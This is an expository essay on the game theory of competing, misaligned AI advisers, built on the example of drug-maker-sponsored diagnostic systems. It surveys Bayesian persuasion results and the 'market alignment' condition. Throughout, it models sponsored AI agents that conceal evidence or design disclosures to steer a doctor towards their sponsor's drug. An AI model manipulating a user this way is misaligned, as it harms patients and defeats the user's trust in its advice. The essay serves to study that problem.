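# Whether competition among AI agents yields outcomes aligned with human utility

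## The question, and the game theory needed to state it

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to serve the aims of the people who use them. Most alignment research deals with one system at a time. A smaller line of theory, which borrows from the economics of information, takes the systems' biases as given and examines whether a person who can consult several rival systems might do as well as she would with one that shared her aims. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) is the leading formal treatment.

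Their running example is a doctor who must choose a drug for a patient and can consult several diagnostic AI systems, each sponsored by a different drug maker. Other things being equal, each system favours the better treatment, but it also favours its sponsor's product, and the doctor knows this. Consulting several biased systems may help her no more than consulting one. However, a system that gains when she prescribes drug B has a reason to supply evidence that the sponsor of drug A would rather leave out.

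Sponsors have tilted medical software before. Practice Fusion, a San Francisco seller of electronic health records software, admitted taking kickbacks from a major opioid company in return for using the software to influence prescribing, as the US Department of Justice announced in *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* (2020). It had asked for nearly a million dollars to create an on-screen alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The opioid company's marketing department financed the payment and had a hand in the design. (Thirteen similar arrangements with drug companies appear in the civil settlement as allegations only.)

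Language models can favour a product even when no sponsor has trained them. Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave twelve models identical clinical cases, with or without a labelled drug advertisement just before the case. The models chose the advertised drug 48 per cent of the time with the advertisement and 35 per cent without it, as HealthDay reported in *AI Health Advice Can Be Influenced By Drug Advertising, Study Warns* (2026). The advertisements shifted choices among reasonable treatments but did not increase recommendations of drugs that lacked supporting evidence, so a doctor who checked a single answer for soundness could easily miss the effect. Nearly two in three American doctors now use OpenEvidence, a medical search engine funded by advertising, according to Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026), though nobody claims that its advertisements determine which therapies it recommends.

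### What counts as an aligned outcome

An "aligned outcome" here is one in which the user does as well, on average, as she would with a single AI agent whose aims were exactly hers. The definition concerns only results, so the sponsored systems can stay as biased as they were at release, and none of them has to care about the patient. The agents in this model only talk, and the doctor writes the prescription, so an agent can affect the outcome only by influencing what she believes.

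In game theory, the *state* of the world is whatever is relevant to a decision but hidden from the person making it, such as which drug would help a patient. An *action* is something that person can choose to do. A *utility function* assigns a number to each pair of action and state, with higher numbers for outcomes the player prefers. Saying that an AI agent "wants" an outcome is shorthand for its utility being higher for that outcome.

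Suppose exactly one of two drugs, A and B, suits the patient. The doctor's utility is 1 if she prescribes the suitable drug and 0 otherwise. The agent sponsored by A's maker might get 0.4 if the prescribed drug suits the patient, plus 0.6 if it is A. Its utility is therefore 1 for a correct prescription of A, 0.6 for a mistaken one, 0.4 for a correct prescription of B and 0 for a mistaken one. The agent's utility depends partly on whether the drug suits the patient, but it prefers A whichever drug is suitable.

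The doctor does not know the state, so she compares the *expected utilities* of her actions. To calculate an action's expected utility, she multiplies its utility in each state by the probability of that state and adds up the results. If she thinks there is a 0.3 chance that A is the suitable drug, prescribing A has an expected utility of 0.3 and prescribing B has one of 0.7, so she prescribes B.

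Her *prior* is her belief before she receives any evidence, and her *posterior* is her belief afterwards. Bayes's rule gives the posterior probability of a state as the share of cases in which that state is true, among all the cases that would have produced the evidence. To apply the rule to a message, she has to know how the sender decides what to send. For example, she learns little from "Prescribe A" if the system recommends A to everybody.

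Game theorists look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium is stable, but its outcome may not be good. For example, two firms can be in equilibrium when both spend heavily on advertising, even though both would earn more if neither did. A game may also have many equilibria, some much worse for the user than others.

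The order of moves also matters. In a *Stackelberg* game, a leader moves first and a follower sees the move and responds, so the leader chooses with that response in mind. The doctor's situation has several leaders (the AI agents or the companies behind them) and one follower (the doctor).

### A truthful informant who leaves the judge no better off

The simplest case has one leader. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict a defendant. Both start with the same prior probability of guilt, 0.3. The judge's utility is 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one. The prosecutor's utility is 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty.

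The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask an expert witness. The law requires him to report the full results. He cannot lie, but he can choose how well the investigation separates the guilty from the innocent.

With no investigation the judge acquits everyone, since innocence is likelier than guilt. With one that settles the matter completely, she convicts the guilty 30 per cent. The prosecutor can do better than either. His best investigation has two possible results, which may be labelled *g* and *i*. A guilty defendant always produces *g*. An innocent defendant produces *g* with probability 3/7 and *i* with probability 4/7. When the judge sees *g*, Bayes's rule gives

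$$\Pr(\text{guilty} \mid g) = \frac{1 \times 0.3}{1 \times 0.3 + \tfrac{3}{7} \times 0.7} = \frac{0.3}{0.6} = 0.5.$$

At 0.5 she is indifferent between the two verdicts, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the prosecutor prefers. The result barely depends on this assumption, because a probability slightly below 3/7 would make her strictly prefer to convict. She convicts 60 per cent of defendants even though she knows that 70 per cent are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

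Counting out 100 typical defendants shows what the judge has gained.

| Investigation | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted | Just verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Fully informative | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Prosecutor's best | 30 | 30 | 70 |

The investigation gives the judge true information, but she gains nothing from it. Without the investigation she frees 30 guilty people, and with it she convicts 30 innocent ones, so she reaches 70 just verdicts either way. The prosecutor mixes innocent defendants into the *g* group until the judge is barely willing to convict. At that point she would do equally well by acquitting the group, as she would have done had he told her nothing.

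The same arithmetic applies to a doctor with one sponsored system. Suppose A is the suitable drug for 30 patients in 100, and the agent has the utility described earlier. Its best policy is to recommend A to all 30 and to 30 of the remaining 70. The doctor follows the advice and prescribes correctly 70 times in 100, as often as if she had prescribed B to everyone without consulting the system. The courtroom result also holds more broadly. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) prove that a person guessing a string of independent yes-or-no facts gains nothing from an AI sender that uses the best policy for getting as many "yes" guesses as possible.

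### Why deploying a model counts as commitment

Games of this kind are called *Bayesian persuasion*. An informed party commits in advance to a policy for what it will reveal, and a receiver who knows the policy then updates her beliefs and acts. The prosecutor's success depends on this commitment. If he could write whatever report he liked after seeing the result, he would always write *g*. The judge would expect this, learn nothing from the report and acquit everyone.

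Kamenica and Gentzkow concede that the commitment assumption is strong, but they list settings where it is close to true. US prosecutors have a constitutional duty to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and drug companies must submit a trial's design to the regulator before gathering any data. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that a sender who can commit does at least as well as under any other form of communication, so a model with commitment describes the best case for a lone manipulator.

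Collina and colleagues treat deploying a trained AI model as the act of commitment. A company trains the model at great expense, fixes its weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) and releases it. The deployed model keeps little memory between sessions. The company has thereby fixed a *conversation rule*, a policy for what to say next given what the agent knows and what the user and the agent have said so far. In practice, the rule could be a particular model together with its provider's safety layer and refusal policy. On the theory's account, a doctor observes the rule by knowing which product she is using and how it has answered her and others in the past, even though she does not read the weights.

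That last step requires a lot from the user. The argument is also weaker for systems that change from week to week or keep memory between sessions. Collina and colleagues accept that models without commitment may describe AI agents better as the agents become more changeable.

### The game with several agents

The main game extends the courtroom example in three ways. There are several informed parties, the user may know things that they do not, and the user and these parties converse over several rounds, whereas the prosecutor delivered one report. All players start with the same prior over the state and over everyone's observations.

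1. Each AI agent commits to a conversation rule, and all of them do so at the same time.
2. The user observes the rules. She then settles how she will question the agents and how she will turn their answers into a decision.
3. Chance picks the state, what the user observes and what the agents observe. The doctor sees her patient, for instance, while the agents hold the pharmacological evidence. All the agents have the same information.
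4. The user talks with every agent for a fixed number of rounds, in separate private conversations. She may carry what she hears from one agent into her questions to another.
5. She acts, and every player receives the utility that its own function gives to her action in the true state.

In step 2, the user chooses her best response, with a fixed rule for breaking ties, so the agents can work out in advance how she will react to any set of conversation rules. This leaves a game among the agents in step 1, whose equilibria are Nash equilibria. Each agent evaluates its conversation rule by considering what would happen if it alone switched to a different one and the user adjusted her response.

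The payments in step 5 depend only on what the user does, so an agent gets nothing for being consulted or believed. If the doctor prescribes drug A because a rival's system persuaded her, the agent sponsored by A's maker gains as much as if it had persuaded her itself. Collina and colleagues contrast this with AI safety via debate, a proposal in which two AI agents argue before a human judge and each aims only to be declared the winner. The assumption that payments depend only on the user's action suits a drug maker, which earns its money from prescriptions. It is a much worse fit for a company that sells subscriptions, and agents that profit from being chosen need a different model.

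### Two yardsticks for the user

How well could the doctor possibly do? The *first-best utility* is the expected utility she would get if she knew everything that she and the agents know. Write $u(a,y)$ for her utility from action $a$ in state $y$, $x_A$ for what she observes and $x_B$ for what the agents observe. Then

$$\text{OPT} = \mathbb{E}_{x_A,x_B}\Big[\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_y\big[u(a,y)\mid x_A,x_B\big]\Big].$$

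The inner expectation is needed because the pooled knowledge may still leave the state uncertain, just as a doctor with all the available evidence sometimes picks the wrong drug. No conversation can beat OPT, since talking to the agents cannot tell her more than direct access to their information would.

The *aligned benchmark* is the expected utility she would get from a single agent that shares her utility function. That agent would choose the conversation rule that gives her the highest expected utility when she responds as well as she can. The benchmark never exceeds OPT, and it falls below OPT when the messages can't carry enough of what the agent knows. Suppose four drugs are equally likely to be the right one, the agent knows which it is, and it can send a single yes-or-no message. Even an aligned agent can only narrow the choice to two, so the doctor is right half the time, while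 OPT corresponds to being right every time. When the messages can carry everything the agent knows, the benchmark equals OPT. In the courtroom example both equal 1, while the judge gets only 0.7 with the prosecutor.

The aligned benchmark is the fair standard for judging competition because it counts only the losses caused by the rival agents' differing aims, not those caused by a narrow communication channel. Some equilibria meet it easily. If full disclosure is possible and two agents both practise it, neither can change what the doctor does by withholding information, because she hears it from the other. Full disclosure is therefore an equilibrium whatever the agents want. But there may be other equilibria in which every agent conceals information, and a market is not guaranteed to settle on full disclosure. Collina and colleagues therefore require that the user come close to the aligned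 benchmark in every equilibrium. They prove that she does when her utility function is close to a weighted sum of the agents' utility functions and a further condition on how she responds to them holds.

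## What one informed party reveals, and what several rivals reveal

The judge gained nothing from the prosecutor's investigation, but a listener can sometimes benefit from a self-interested adviser. Yachbes and Tardos calculate the most a listener can gain from a single misaligned AI agent, which gives a baseline for judging what competition adds.

### One misaligned agent

In the model, the state is a string of $n$ bits, each 0 or 1. Suppose one company makes six drugs, and each bit records whether a particular drug suits the patient. The doctor says yes or no to each drug and scores a point for every correct answer. The company's agent knows the whole string and scores a point for every yes, whether or not it is correct. As in the courtroom, the agent commits to a policy for what to tell the doctor, and she knows the policy.

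Let $R_0$ be the score she expects if she relies on her prior alone. When the agent uses a policy that is best for itself, her expected score is at most

$$\frac{n+R_0}{2}.$$

A fully informed doctor would score $n$, so the agent gives her at most half the gain that full information would. Guessing from the prior already gets at least half the bits right, so her score can grow by a factor of at most 3/2.

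The proof bounds the sum of the doctor's and the agent's scores. For a bit with true value $x$, the doctor's point for a correct answer and the agent's point for a yes answer add up to at most $1+x$. If bit $i$ is 1 with prior probability $p_i$, their expected scores add up to at most $\sum_i(1+p_i)$, so the doctor's expected score is at most that total minus the agent's.

The agent can always earn a fair amount. It draws a decoy string at random from the prior and shows the doctor both strings without marking the true one. Each is equally likely to be true, so she is willing to say yes wherever either string has a 1, which happens at bit $i$ with probability $2p_i-p_i^2$. The agent's best policy earns at least this much, so the doctor's score is at most

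$$\sum_i(1+p_i)-\sum_i(2p_i-p_i^2)=n-\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\le n-\frac{n-R_0}{2}.$$

The last step holds because $p_i(1-p_i)$ is at least half of $\min(p_i, 1-p_i)$, and these minimums add up to $n-R_0$, the number of mistakes she expects when guessing from the prior.

Any gain must come from correlations between the bits, which can stop the agent from obscuring one bit without revealing others. In a six-bit example, Yachbes and Tardos show that her score rises from 3.1 to 3.9 while the agent collects five yeses on average. One of the agent's messages narrows the state to two strings that differ only in the last two bits, so she learns the first four for certain. An aligned agent with the same knowledge would have told her all six bits. The largest possible improvement lies between this example's factor of 39/31, about 1.26, and the ceiling of 3/2.

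### Evidence that nobody can forge

The belief that rivalry brings out the truth is much older than these models and underlies adversarial trials and the protection of free speech. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined it for parties who provide verifiable information. These parties can omit evidence but cannot fake it, and they make no commitment in advance.

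A decision-maker can learn from what an informed party leaves out. If a doctor knows that a drug maker has run a trial and would have shown her a good result, she can treat a missing result as a bad one. Milgrom and Roberts therefore find that a sophisticated decision-maker who knows the relevant variables and the parties' preferences may not need competition at all. Competition is not generally enough for a decision-maker who is unsophisticated or poorly informed, although it can help when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

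According to *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011), full revelation is the only equilibrium if, in every state, some sender wants that state known. Two rival drug makers meet this condition if, whatever the state, at least one of their drugs works, because its maker wants the doctor to know. The condition fails if there is a state in which neither drug works, because neither maker wants the doctor to find that out.

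### Two firms that do better by keeping quiet

Gentzkow and Kamenica, the economists behind the courtroom example, return to senders who commit in advance. They begin with a case in which competition reduces the information consumers get. Two firms each sell a drug that works well for a given consumer with probability 0.2, independently of the other drug. Half of consumers always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy the better-looking drug only if it is more likely than not to work well for them. Each firm either discloses nothing or lets every consumer find out whether its own drug works for them. The table gives the firms' market shares, with firm 1's first.

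| | Firm 2 discloses nothing | Firm 2 discloses |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 discloses nothing** | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.40, 0.20 |
| **Firm 1 discloses** | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.34, 0.34 |

A firm that discloses alone wins the cautious consumers for whom its drug works, but it sends most of the others to its rival. Each firm therefore does better by staying silent, whatever the other does, so consumers learn nothing. If the two firms formed a cartel, they would disclose everything, because they would gain the cautious buyers without losing anyone to a rival.

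The problem is that neither firm can reveal anything about the other's drug. Gentzkow and Kamenica call a setting *Blackwell-connected* if, whatever the others disclose, each sender can alone produce any outcome that is more informative than those disclosures and that the group could produce together. A setting qualifies if each firm may test both drugs on as many groups of patients as it likes, but not if each may test only its own drug or if the number of tests per firm is capped.

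In a Blackwell-connected setting, the senders' joint optimum is never more informative than an equilibrium. If it were, at least one sender would prefer it to the equilibrium, because it maximises the senders' total payoff. Because the setting is Blackwell-connected, that sender could reach the joint optimum alone by disclosing more, but in equilibrium no sender wants to deviate. When a setting is not Blackwell-connected, competition reduces information for some sender preferences.

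All the agents in Collina and colleagues' game hold the same information, which removes the obstacle in the drug example. Limits on communication can bring that obstacle back, since two agents with one yes-or-no message each can convey more than either could alone. The theorem also guarantees little when every agent wants to conceal the same thing, because their joint optimum conceals it too, and doing no worse than that is little help to the user.

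### Why a good equilibrium always exists and may never occur

Full revelation by two senders is an equilibrium because neither can hide information that the other reveals. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) point out in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* that this holds even if every sender would rather disclose nothing. A lone sender can withhold information because the receiver has no other source for it.

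Now consider a case with two prosecutors who both want convictions. If both disclose everything, the judge convicts the 30 guilty defendants in every 100, and neither prosecutor can change that alone. But it is also an equilibrium for the first to run the investigation that gets 60 convictions and the second to run none, since no investigation can produce more than 60. The judge is then back to 70 just verdicts, and both prosecutors prefer this outcome.

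The prosecutors' preference for the worse equilibrium follows from a general result. Gentzkow and Kamenica show that in any Blackwell-connected setting, if one equilibrium is more informative than another, every sender likes the less informative one at least as much, because a sender who preferred the more informative one could have moved there by disclosing more. They regard the "excessively informative" equilibria as failures of coordination among the senders. A user who expects full revelation merely because it is an equilibrium is therefore relying on her advisers failing to coordinate.

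### Testing the sponsored systems

To find all the equilibria, Gentzkow and Kamenica assume each sender can run any investigation, including one whose results depend on its rivals' results. With at least two senders, an outcome is then an equilibrium exactly when, for every belief the receiver could end up with under that outcome, no sender would gain by revealing more.

The doctor's two sponsored systems illustrate this rule. Suppose she is left believing that drug A is suitable with probability 0.6, so she prescribes it. B's agent gets 0.4 if the prescription is suitable and another 0.6 if it is B. If the agent reveals nothing, it expects 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If it reveals which drug is suitable, it gets 0.4 when that is A and 1 when that is B, for an expected 0.64, so it reveals the answer. A's agent does the same whenever the doctor leans towards B, so in every equilibrium she learns which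 drug suits the patient, whereas either agent alone would have left her no better off.

More bias does no harm here. The two agents' utilities have the form

$$v_A=f+b\,g,\qquad v_B=f-b\,g,$$

where $f$ is what they have in common (an interest in a suitable prescription), $g$ is what they fight over (which product she prescribes) and $b$ measures how much they care about the fight. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that raising $b$ can remove equilibria but never adds any, and full revelation always survives. The worst equilibrium for the doctor therefore cannot get worse as the sponsors push harder.

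These results depend on strong assumptions. Every sender must be able to produce any signal at no cost, and must have no private information that its choice of signal would reveal. The receiver must also be able to process everything she hears, so that no sender can hide a rival's evidence among useless messages. This last assumption seems optimistic for a busy doctor reading several long answers.

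### Senders with exactly opposed interests

Two rival laboratories usually cannot arrange to make the same errors. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, assume that each sender's results depend on the truth but are otherwise unrelated to the other senders' results. They also assume that the senders' interests are *zero-sum*, meaning whatever one gains, the others lose.

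If a defence lawyer who wants acquittals replaces the second prosecutor, either side can bring the number of convictions to exactly 30 by disclosing everything. Since one side's gain is the other's loss, every equilibrium must therefore produce 30 convictions. If the defence's investigation clears only 63 of the 70 innocent defendants, for example, the prosecutor can stay silent and the judge will convict the remaining 30 guilty and 7 innocent people, so the defence would do better to clear all 70.

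Noisier evidence gives the same result. If the defence leaves any doubt about the innocent, the prosecutor can produce evidence of guilt that is uncertain but strong enough that the defence's inconclusive findings cannot outweigh it. The judge then convicts some innocent people as well as the guilty, for a total of more than 30. The defence can likewise exploit any doubt the prosecutor leaves, so the judge always learns the truth.

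With more than two states, Ravindran and Cui need one further condition, which they call "globally nonlinear" preferences, to show that every equilibrium reveals the state. For every pair of states, at least one sender's expected payoff must not follow a straight line when plotted against the receiver's belief, as that belief moves from certainty of one state to certainty of the other. If every sender's graph is a straight line for some pair, no sender cares whether the receiver can tell those two states apart.

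The theorem holds even if only a subset of the senders has zero-sum interests. One exactly opposed pair in a market with many senders could therefore be enough for full revelation, if the pair's preferences meet the nonlinearity condition. When interests are only close to zero-sum, all equilibria are still close to full revelation.

Competition is much less reliable at revealing information when senders' preferences are further from zero-sum. Ravindran and Cui find cases in which adding a sender creates an equilibrium less informative than any that existed before. They also find that, with the $f \pm b\,g$ preferences, raising $b$ can produce strictly less informative equilibria when senders' results are independent. The reassuring result about more bias thus depends on senders being able to tie their disclosures to one another's. In Collina and colleagues' game, the user may carry one agent's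 answer to the next, which gives the agents some of that ability, though not necessarily all of it.

A limited choice of evidence can also prevent competition between directly opposed senders from revealing much. In one of Ravindran and Cui's examples, each of two such senders would run a fairly informative experiment if it were alone. When they compete, both choose experiments that reveal almost nothing, because even a little extra evidence from the rival would spoil the belief each is trying to produce.

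### Taking turns, paying for evidence, and picking one sender

All these senders speak at the same time. If they spoke in turn, one might withhold something it would like the receiver to know, because saying it would provoke a rival into revealing more. Li and Norman (2018) study this sequential case and, according to Ravindran and Cui, find that simultaneous persuasion cannot generate less information than sequential persuasion.

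*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosing verifiable information is costly, one sender's disclosure can weaken another's incentive to disclose, so a receiver can be worse off with more senders.

In the experiment *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye (2021) compared one sender with two competing senders who revealed information in turn. The two senders revealed more in total than the single sender, and the receiver earned more, but competition did not produce full information.

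In *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), Gradwohl and colleagues instead have the senders compete to be the only one the receiver deals with. The senders commit to their signals, and the receiver then chooses one of them. A sender that withholds too much risks losing her to a more informative rival and having no influence over her decision. If the senders are even slightly uncertain about each other's preferences, the receiver gets the whole benefit of their information in every equilibrium. According to Collina and colleagues, this result relies on each sender having some chance of being perfectly aligned with the receiver. The chance can be tiny, but someone who doubts that anybody can build a perfectly aligned AI agent may not accept even that.

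### What remained open for AI agents

Collina and colleagues list large state spaces among the cases that earlier work could not handle. Global nonlinearity cannot hold in a standard model with more states than actions, and patients differ in far more ways than there are drugs to give them. But Ravindran and Cui also show that a receiver with finitely many actions will, in every equilibrium, learn enough to choose her best one, even if she does not learn the exact state, provided that no player is indifferent between two actions in any state. In their example, a politician who would pass the same strong climate law for a medium or a high threat may never learn which she faces, but she always learns whether the threat is low. Likewise, a doctor does not need to distinguish two conditions that call for the same drug.

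A bigger gap is that the persuasion models above leave out conversation, since information flows only from the senders to the receiver. Some of them let the receiver know things that the senders do not, but she cannot tell them. A doctor who mentions her patient's kidney disease changes which part of the pharmacological evidence is worth sending, and this matters a great deal when an agent can send only part of it.

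The remaining gap concerns agents whose interests partly agree with one another. The two sponsored systems' utilities add up to 1.4 when the doctor prescribes the suitable drug and 0.6 when she does not, so their game is not zero-sum. Gentzkow and Kamenica's rule settled that case, but it required a calculation for those particular utilities and applies only to agents that can reveal anything in any form. Their general theorems compare more competition with less, but do not establish how close a user comes to the aligned benchmark when her agents partly oppose each other and partly share her interests.

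## The condition: the user's utility as a weighted sum of the agents' utilities

Two biased agents can together represent the user's interests if one's bias makes up for the other's. Collina and colleagues formalize this idea as *approximate market alignment*, which requires the user's utility to be close to a weighted sum of the agents' utilities plus a constant. The condition involves no messages, beliefs or strategies, so in principle someone could check it before any conversation starts.

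### The formula

As before, $u(a,y)$ is the user's utility. Write $U_i(a,y)$ for the utility of agent $i$, where $i$ runs from 1 to $k$. All utilities lie between 0 and 1. The market alignment condition holds with *alignment error* $\varepsilon$ if there are weights $w_1,\dots,w_k\ge 0$ that add up to 1, and a constant $c$, such that

$$\sup_{a,\,y}\ \Big|\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,U_i(a,y)+c-u(a,y)\Big|\ \le\ \varepsilon .$$

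The weights only have to exist. Nobody in the game needs to know them, and the user does not use them to combine the agents' answers.

The weights cannot be negative, however. If the only agent has the utility function $1-u$, it gains whenever the user loses. A weight of −1 and a constant of 1 would reproduce the user's utility exactly, yet this agent would do its best to keep her ignorant. The constant is harmless, because adding the same number to a player's utility in every outcome changes none of its choices.

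The symbol sup means the largest gap over all actions and states, however unlikely they are. If a weighted sum matches the user's utility in 99 outcomes and misses by 0.5 in the hundredth, its error $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. Under a further condition on how the user responds, the main theorem guarantees that she falls short of the aligned benchmark by at most $2\varepsilon$. Her shortfall is therefore at most 0.1 when the error is 0.05, but she has no guarantee when the error is 0.5.

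### Utility functions as points

The doctor's problem has two drugs and two states, which make four pairs of action and state. A utility function assigns a number to each pair, so it is a point in four-dimensional space. A problem with 100 pairs needs 100 dimensions.

The weighted averages of two points fill the line segment between them, those of three points fill a triangle, and those of four points fill a tetrahedron. The set of all weighted averages is called the *convex hull*. The condition holds if the user's point, after a shift by the constant, is within $\varepsilon$ of some point in the agents' convex hull on every coordinate. The user's point can be in the middle of a triangle whose corners are all far away, so no single agent's utility has to be close to hers.

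A new agent can enlarge the hull but cannot shrink it, so the best achievable error cannot rise as agents join the market. An agent whose point already lies inside the hull leaves it unchanged, and ten near-copies of one model cover little more than the original does. The agents have to be misaligned in sufficiently different ways, according to *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026).

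Strong biases can even help when they are opposed. The two agents with utilities $f+b\,g$ and $f-b\,g$ share the interest $f$ but have opposite interests in $g$. A user with utility $f+t\,g$ is in their convex hull exactly when $t$ is between $-b$ and $b$, so a larger $b$ covers more users. Likewise, in politics, two opposing partisan models cover a moderate but not someone more partisan than every available model.

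### Two drug makers whose biases cancel

In this example, each drug maker's agent gets ½ when the prescription suits the patient and another ½ when the doctor prescribes that maker's drug. The doctor gets 1 for a suitable prescription and 0 otherwise.

| Outcome | A's agent | B's agent | Sum | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She prescribes A, and A suits | 1 | ½ | 1½ | 1 |
| She prescribes B, and B suits | ½ | 1 | 1½ | 1 |
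| She prescribes A, but B suits | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| She prescribes B, but A suits | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |

The agents' utilities always sum to the doctor's utility plus ½. Every prescription earns a bonus for exactly one maker, so the bonuses add the same amount to every row. A weight of 1 on each agent and a constant of −½ therefore give exactly the doctor's utility, even though each agent would rather have its own drug prescribed by mistake than risk losing the sale to a rival whose drug is only probably better.

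These weights add up to 2. If they must add up to 1, the best choice is ½ each with no constant, which gives 0.75 for a suitable prescription and 0.25 for an unsuitable one, an error of 0.25 in each case. The error can't be smaller because, under any weights that add up to 1, a suitable prescription of a given drug scores only ½ more than an unsuitable one, while for the doctor the difference is 1. The two errors must therefore total at least ½, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more.

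Collina and colleagues describe the doctor's utility in such a market as the simple average of the agents' utilities. This is correct only up to scale, since the average has half the range of the doctor's utility. The same problem arises for any user whose utility runs from 0 to 1. A weighted average can span that range only if every agent with a positive weight gets 1 at each of the user's best outcomes and 0 at each of her worst. Every outcome for the doctor is either best or worst, so an exact fit with weights adding up to 1 would mean that both agents were already perfectly aligned.

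The restriction is only a convenience. Collina and colleagues note that their main theorem, and their theorem for a user who picks a single agent, stay the same if the weights add up to some other number $C$. For a user who chooses imperfectly, however, some error terms grow in proportion to $C$, and $C$ grows with the agents' bias. If a share $b$ of each agent's utility depends on selling its own drug, matching the doctor's utility exactly requires weights that add up to $1/(1-b)$, which is 2.5 when $b$ is 0.6 and 10 when $b$ is 0.9. When $b$ reaches 1, the agents' utilities depend only on sales and always add up to 1, so no weights can recover the doctor's utility.

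### A bias that both makers share

The cancellation depends on every drug having a maker with an agent in the market. A variation of the example adds a third drug, C, which is off patent and has no sponsor. Each patient is suited to exactly one of the three drugs, and the two agents have the same utilities as before.

| Outcome | Sum of the agents' utilities | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| She prescribes A or B, and it suits | 1½ | 1 |
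| She prescribes A or B, and it does not suit | ½ | 0 |
| She prescribes C, and it suits | 1 | 1 |
| She prescribes C, and it does not suit | 0 | 0 |

A and B now have a surplus of ½ over C. Shifting weight from one agent to the other moves the surplus between A and B but gives none to C. The smallest possible error is 0.25, with a weight of 1 on each agent and a constant of −0.25. Larger weights do not reduce it.

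The doctor may still do well. Suppose the agents can reveal anything, and she is unsure which drug suits the patient but leans towards A. B's agent gets ½ if A suits and nothing otherwise. If it revealed the truth, it would still get ½ if A suits, and would also get 1 if B suits and ½ if C suits, so it reveals the truth. A's agent does the same when she leans towards B, and either agent does when she leans towards C. She therefore learns the truth in every equilibrium, although the theorem guarantees her only half of the aligned benchmark. The market alignment condition is thus sufficient for a good outcome but not necessary.

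A stronger shared dislike of C substantially worsens the doctor's decisions. Suppose both agents get a utility of 0 whenever she prescribes C, even to patients it suits. Of 100 patients, A suits 40, B suits 40 and C suits 20. Both agents recommend B for the 40 patients it suits and A for the other 60. The doctor follows this advice because A suits two thirds of those 60, so she prescribes correctly for 80 of the 100 patients. With an aligned agent, she would have prescribed correctly for all 100.

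Neither agent gains by telling her about C. A's agent earns ½ on each of the 20 mistaken prescriptions and would earn nothing if she switched to C. B's agent earns nothing from those patients either way. No weighted sum of the agents' utilities gets closer than 0.5 to hers, because both agents score a prescription of C the same whether or not it is suitable, while she values it at 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. In Collina and colleagues' simulations too, competition reliably helped when the condition held but did not always help when it failed.

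### What the condition means for preferences

The economist John Harsanyi studied weighted sums of this kind for a different purpose in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He imagined a planner who ranks social outcomes on behalf of many individuals. If the planner and the individuals all maximise expected utility, and the planner is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, then the planner's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities plus a constant (as stated in Mongin 1994). If the planner must also weakly prefer whatever every individual weakly prefers, the weights can all be non-negative.

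Here the agents take the place of the individuals, and the user takes the place of the planner. A lottery is any assignment of probabilities to outcomes, which are pairs of action and state. If there are finitely many outcomes and the weights may add up to any number, the condition holds with zero error exactly when the user weakly prefers one lottery to another whenever every agent does.

If no agent loses from a change, a non-negative weighted sum of their utilities cannot fall, so a user whose utility is such a sum does not lose either. For the converse, suppose the user's point lies outside the set of all such sums plus constants. A flat boundary then separates her point from that set, and the direction perpendicular to the boundary is a list of positive and negative numbers that add up to zero. After rescaling, the positive numbers are the probabilities of one lottery, and the absolute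 values of the negative numbers are those of another. Every agent weakly prefers the first lottery, but the user strictly prefers the second.

In the milder version of the example with the unpatented drug, a coin toss between A and B that gives a suitable drug 60 per cent of the time is worth 0.55 to each agent. A suitable prescription of C is worth 0.5 to each. Both agents prefer the coin toss, but the doctor gets 0.6 from it and 1 from C.

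Such disagreements also put a lower bound on how badly the condition fails. If all the agents weakly prefer a lottery that is worse for the user, the alignment error $\varepsilon$ is at least half of her loss, because the weighted sum ranks the two lotteries as the agents do and differs from her utility by at most $\varepsilon$ on each. With a coin toss that is right only half the time, both agents are indifferent and the user loses 0.5, which confirms that the smallest possible error in that example is 0.25.

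Looking for something that every agent would trade away is therefore often easier than looking for weights. Drug makers may disagree about which pill a doctor should prescribe, but they could all prefer some pill to a programme of exercise. If exercise works better for a patient, adding more drug makers would not help, but adding an agent sponsored by a health insurer might.

Harsanyi used his theorem to argue for utilitarianism, and Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) recount how Amartya Sen later criticised it as hardly relevant to social ethics. That dispute does not affect the market alignment condition, which does not depend on the weighted sum of the agents' utilities being good. But the theorem gives no reason to expect the condition to hold. A planner who represents the individuals has some reason to defer to them when they are unanimous, but a doctor has no such reason to defer to drug makers'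 agents.

### Agents that miss their target at random

Besides commercial rivalry, random error in training is a reason to expect biases to cancel. Collina and colleagues imagine that every developer tries to build an agent with the user's utility function and fails because alignment is hard. They treat each agent's utility function as an independent random draw whose expected value, for every action and state, equals the user's utility. Any one agent's utility function may be far from the user's, but the errors tend to cancel when the functions are averaged.

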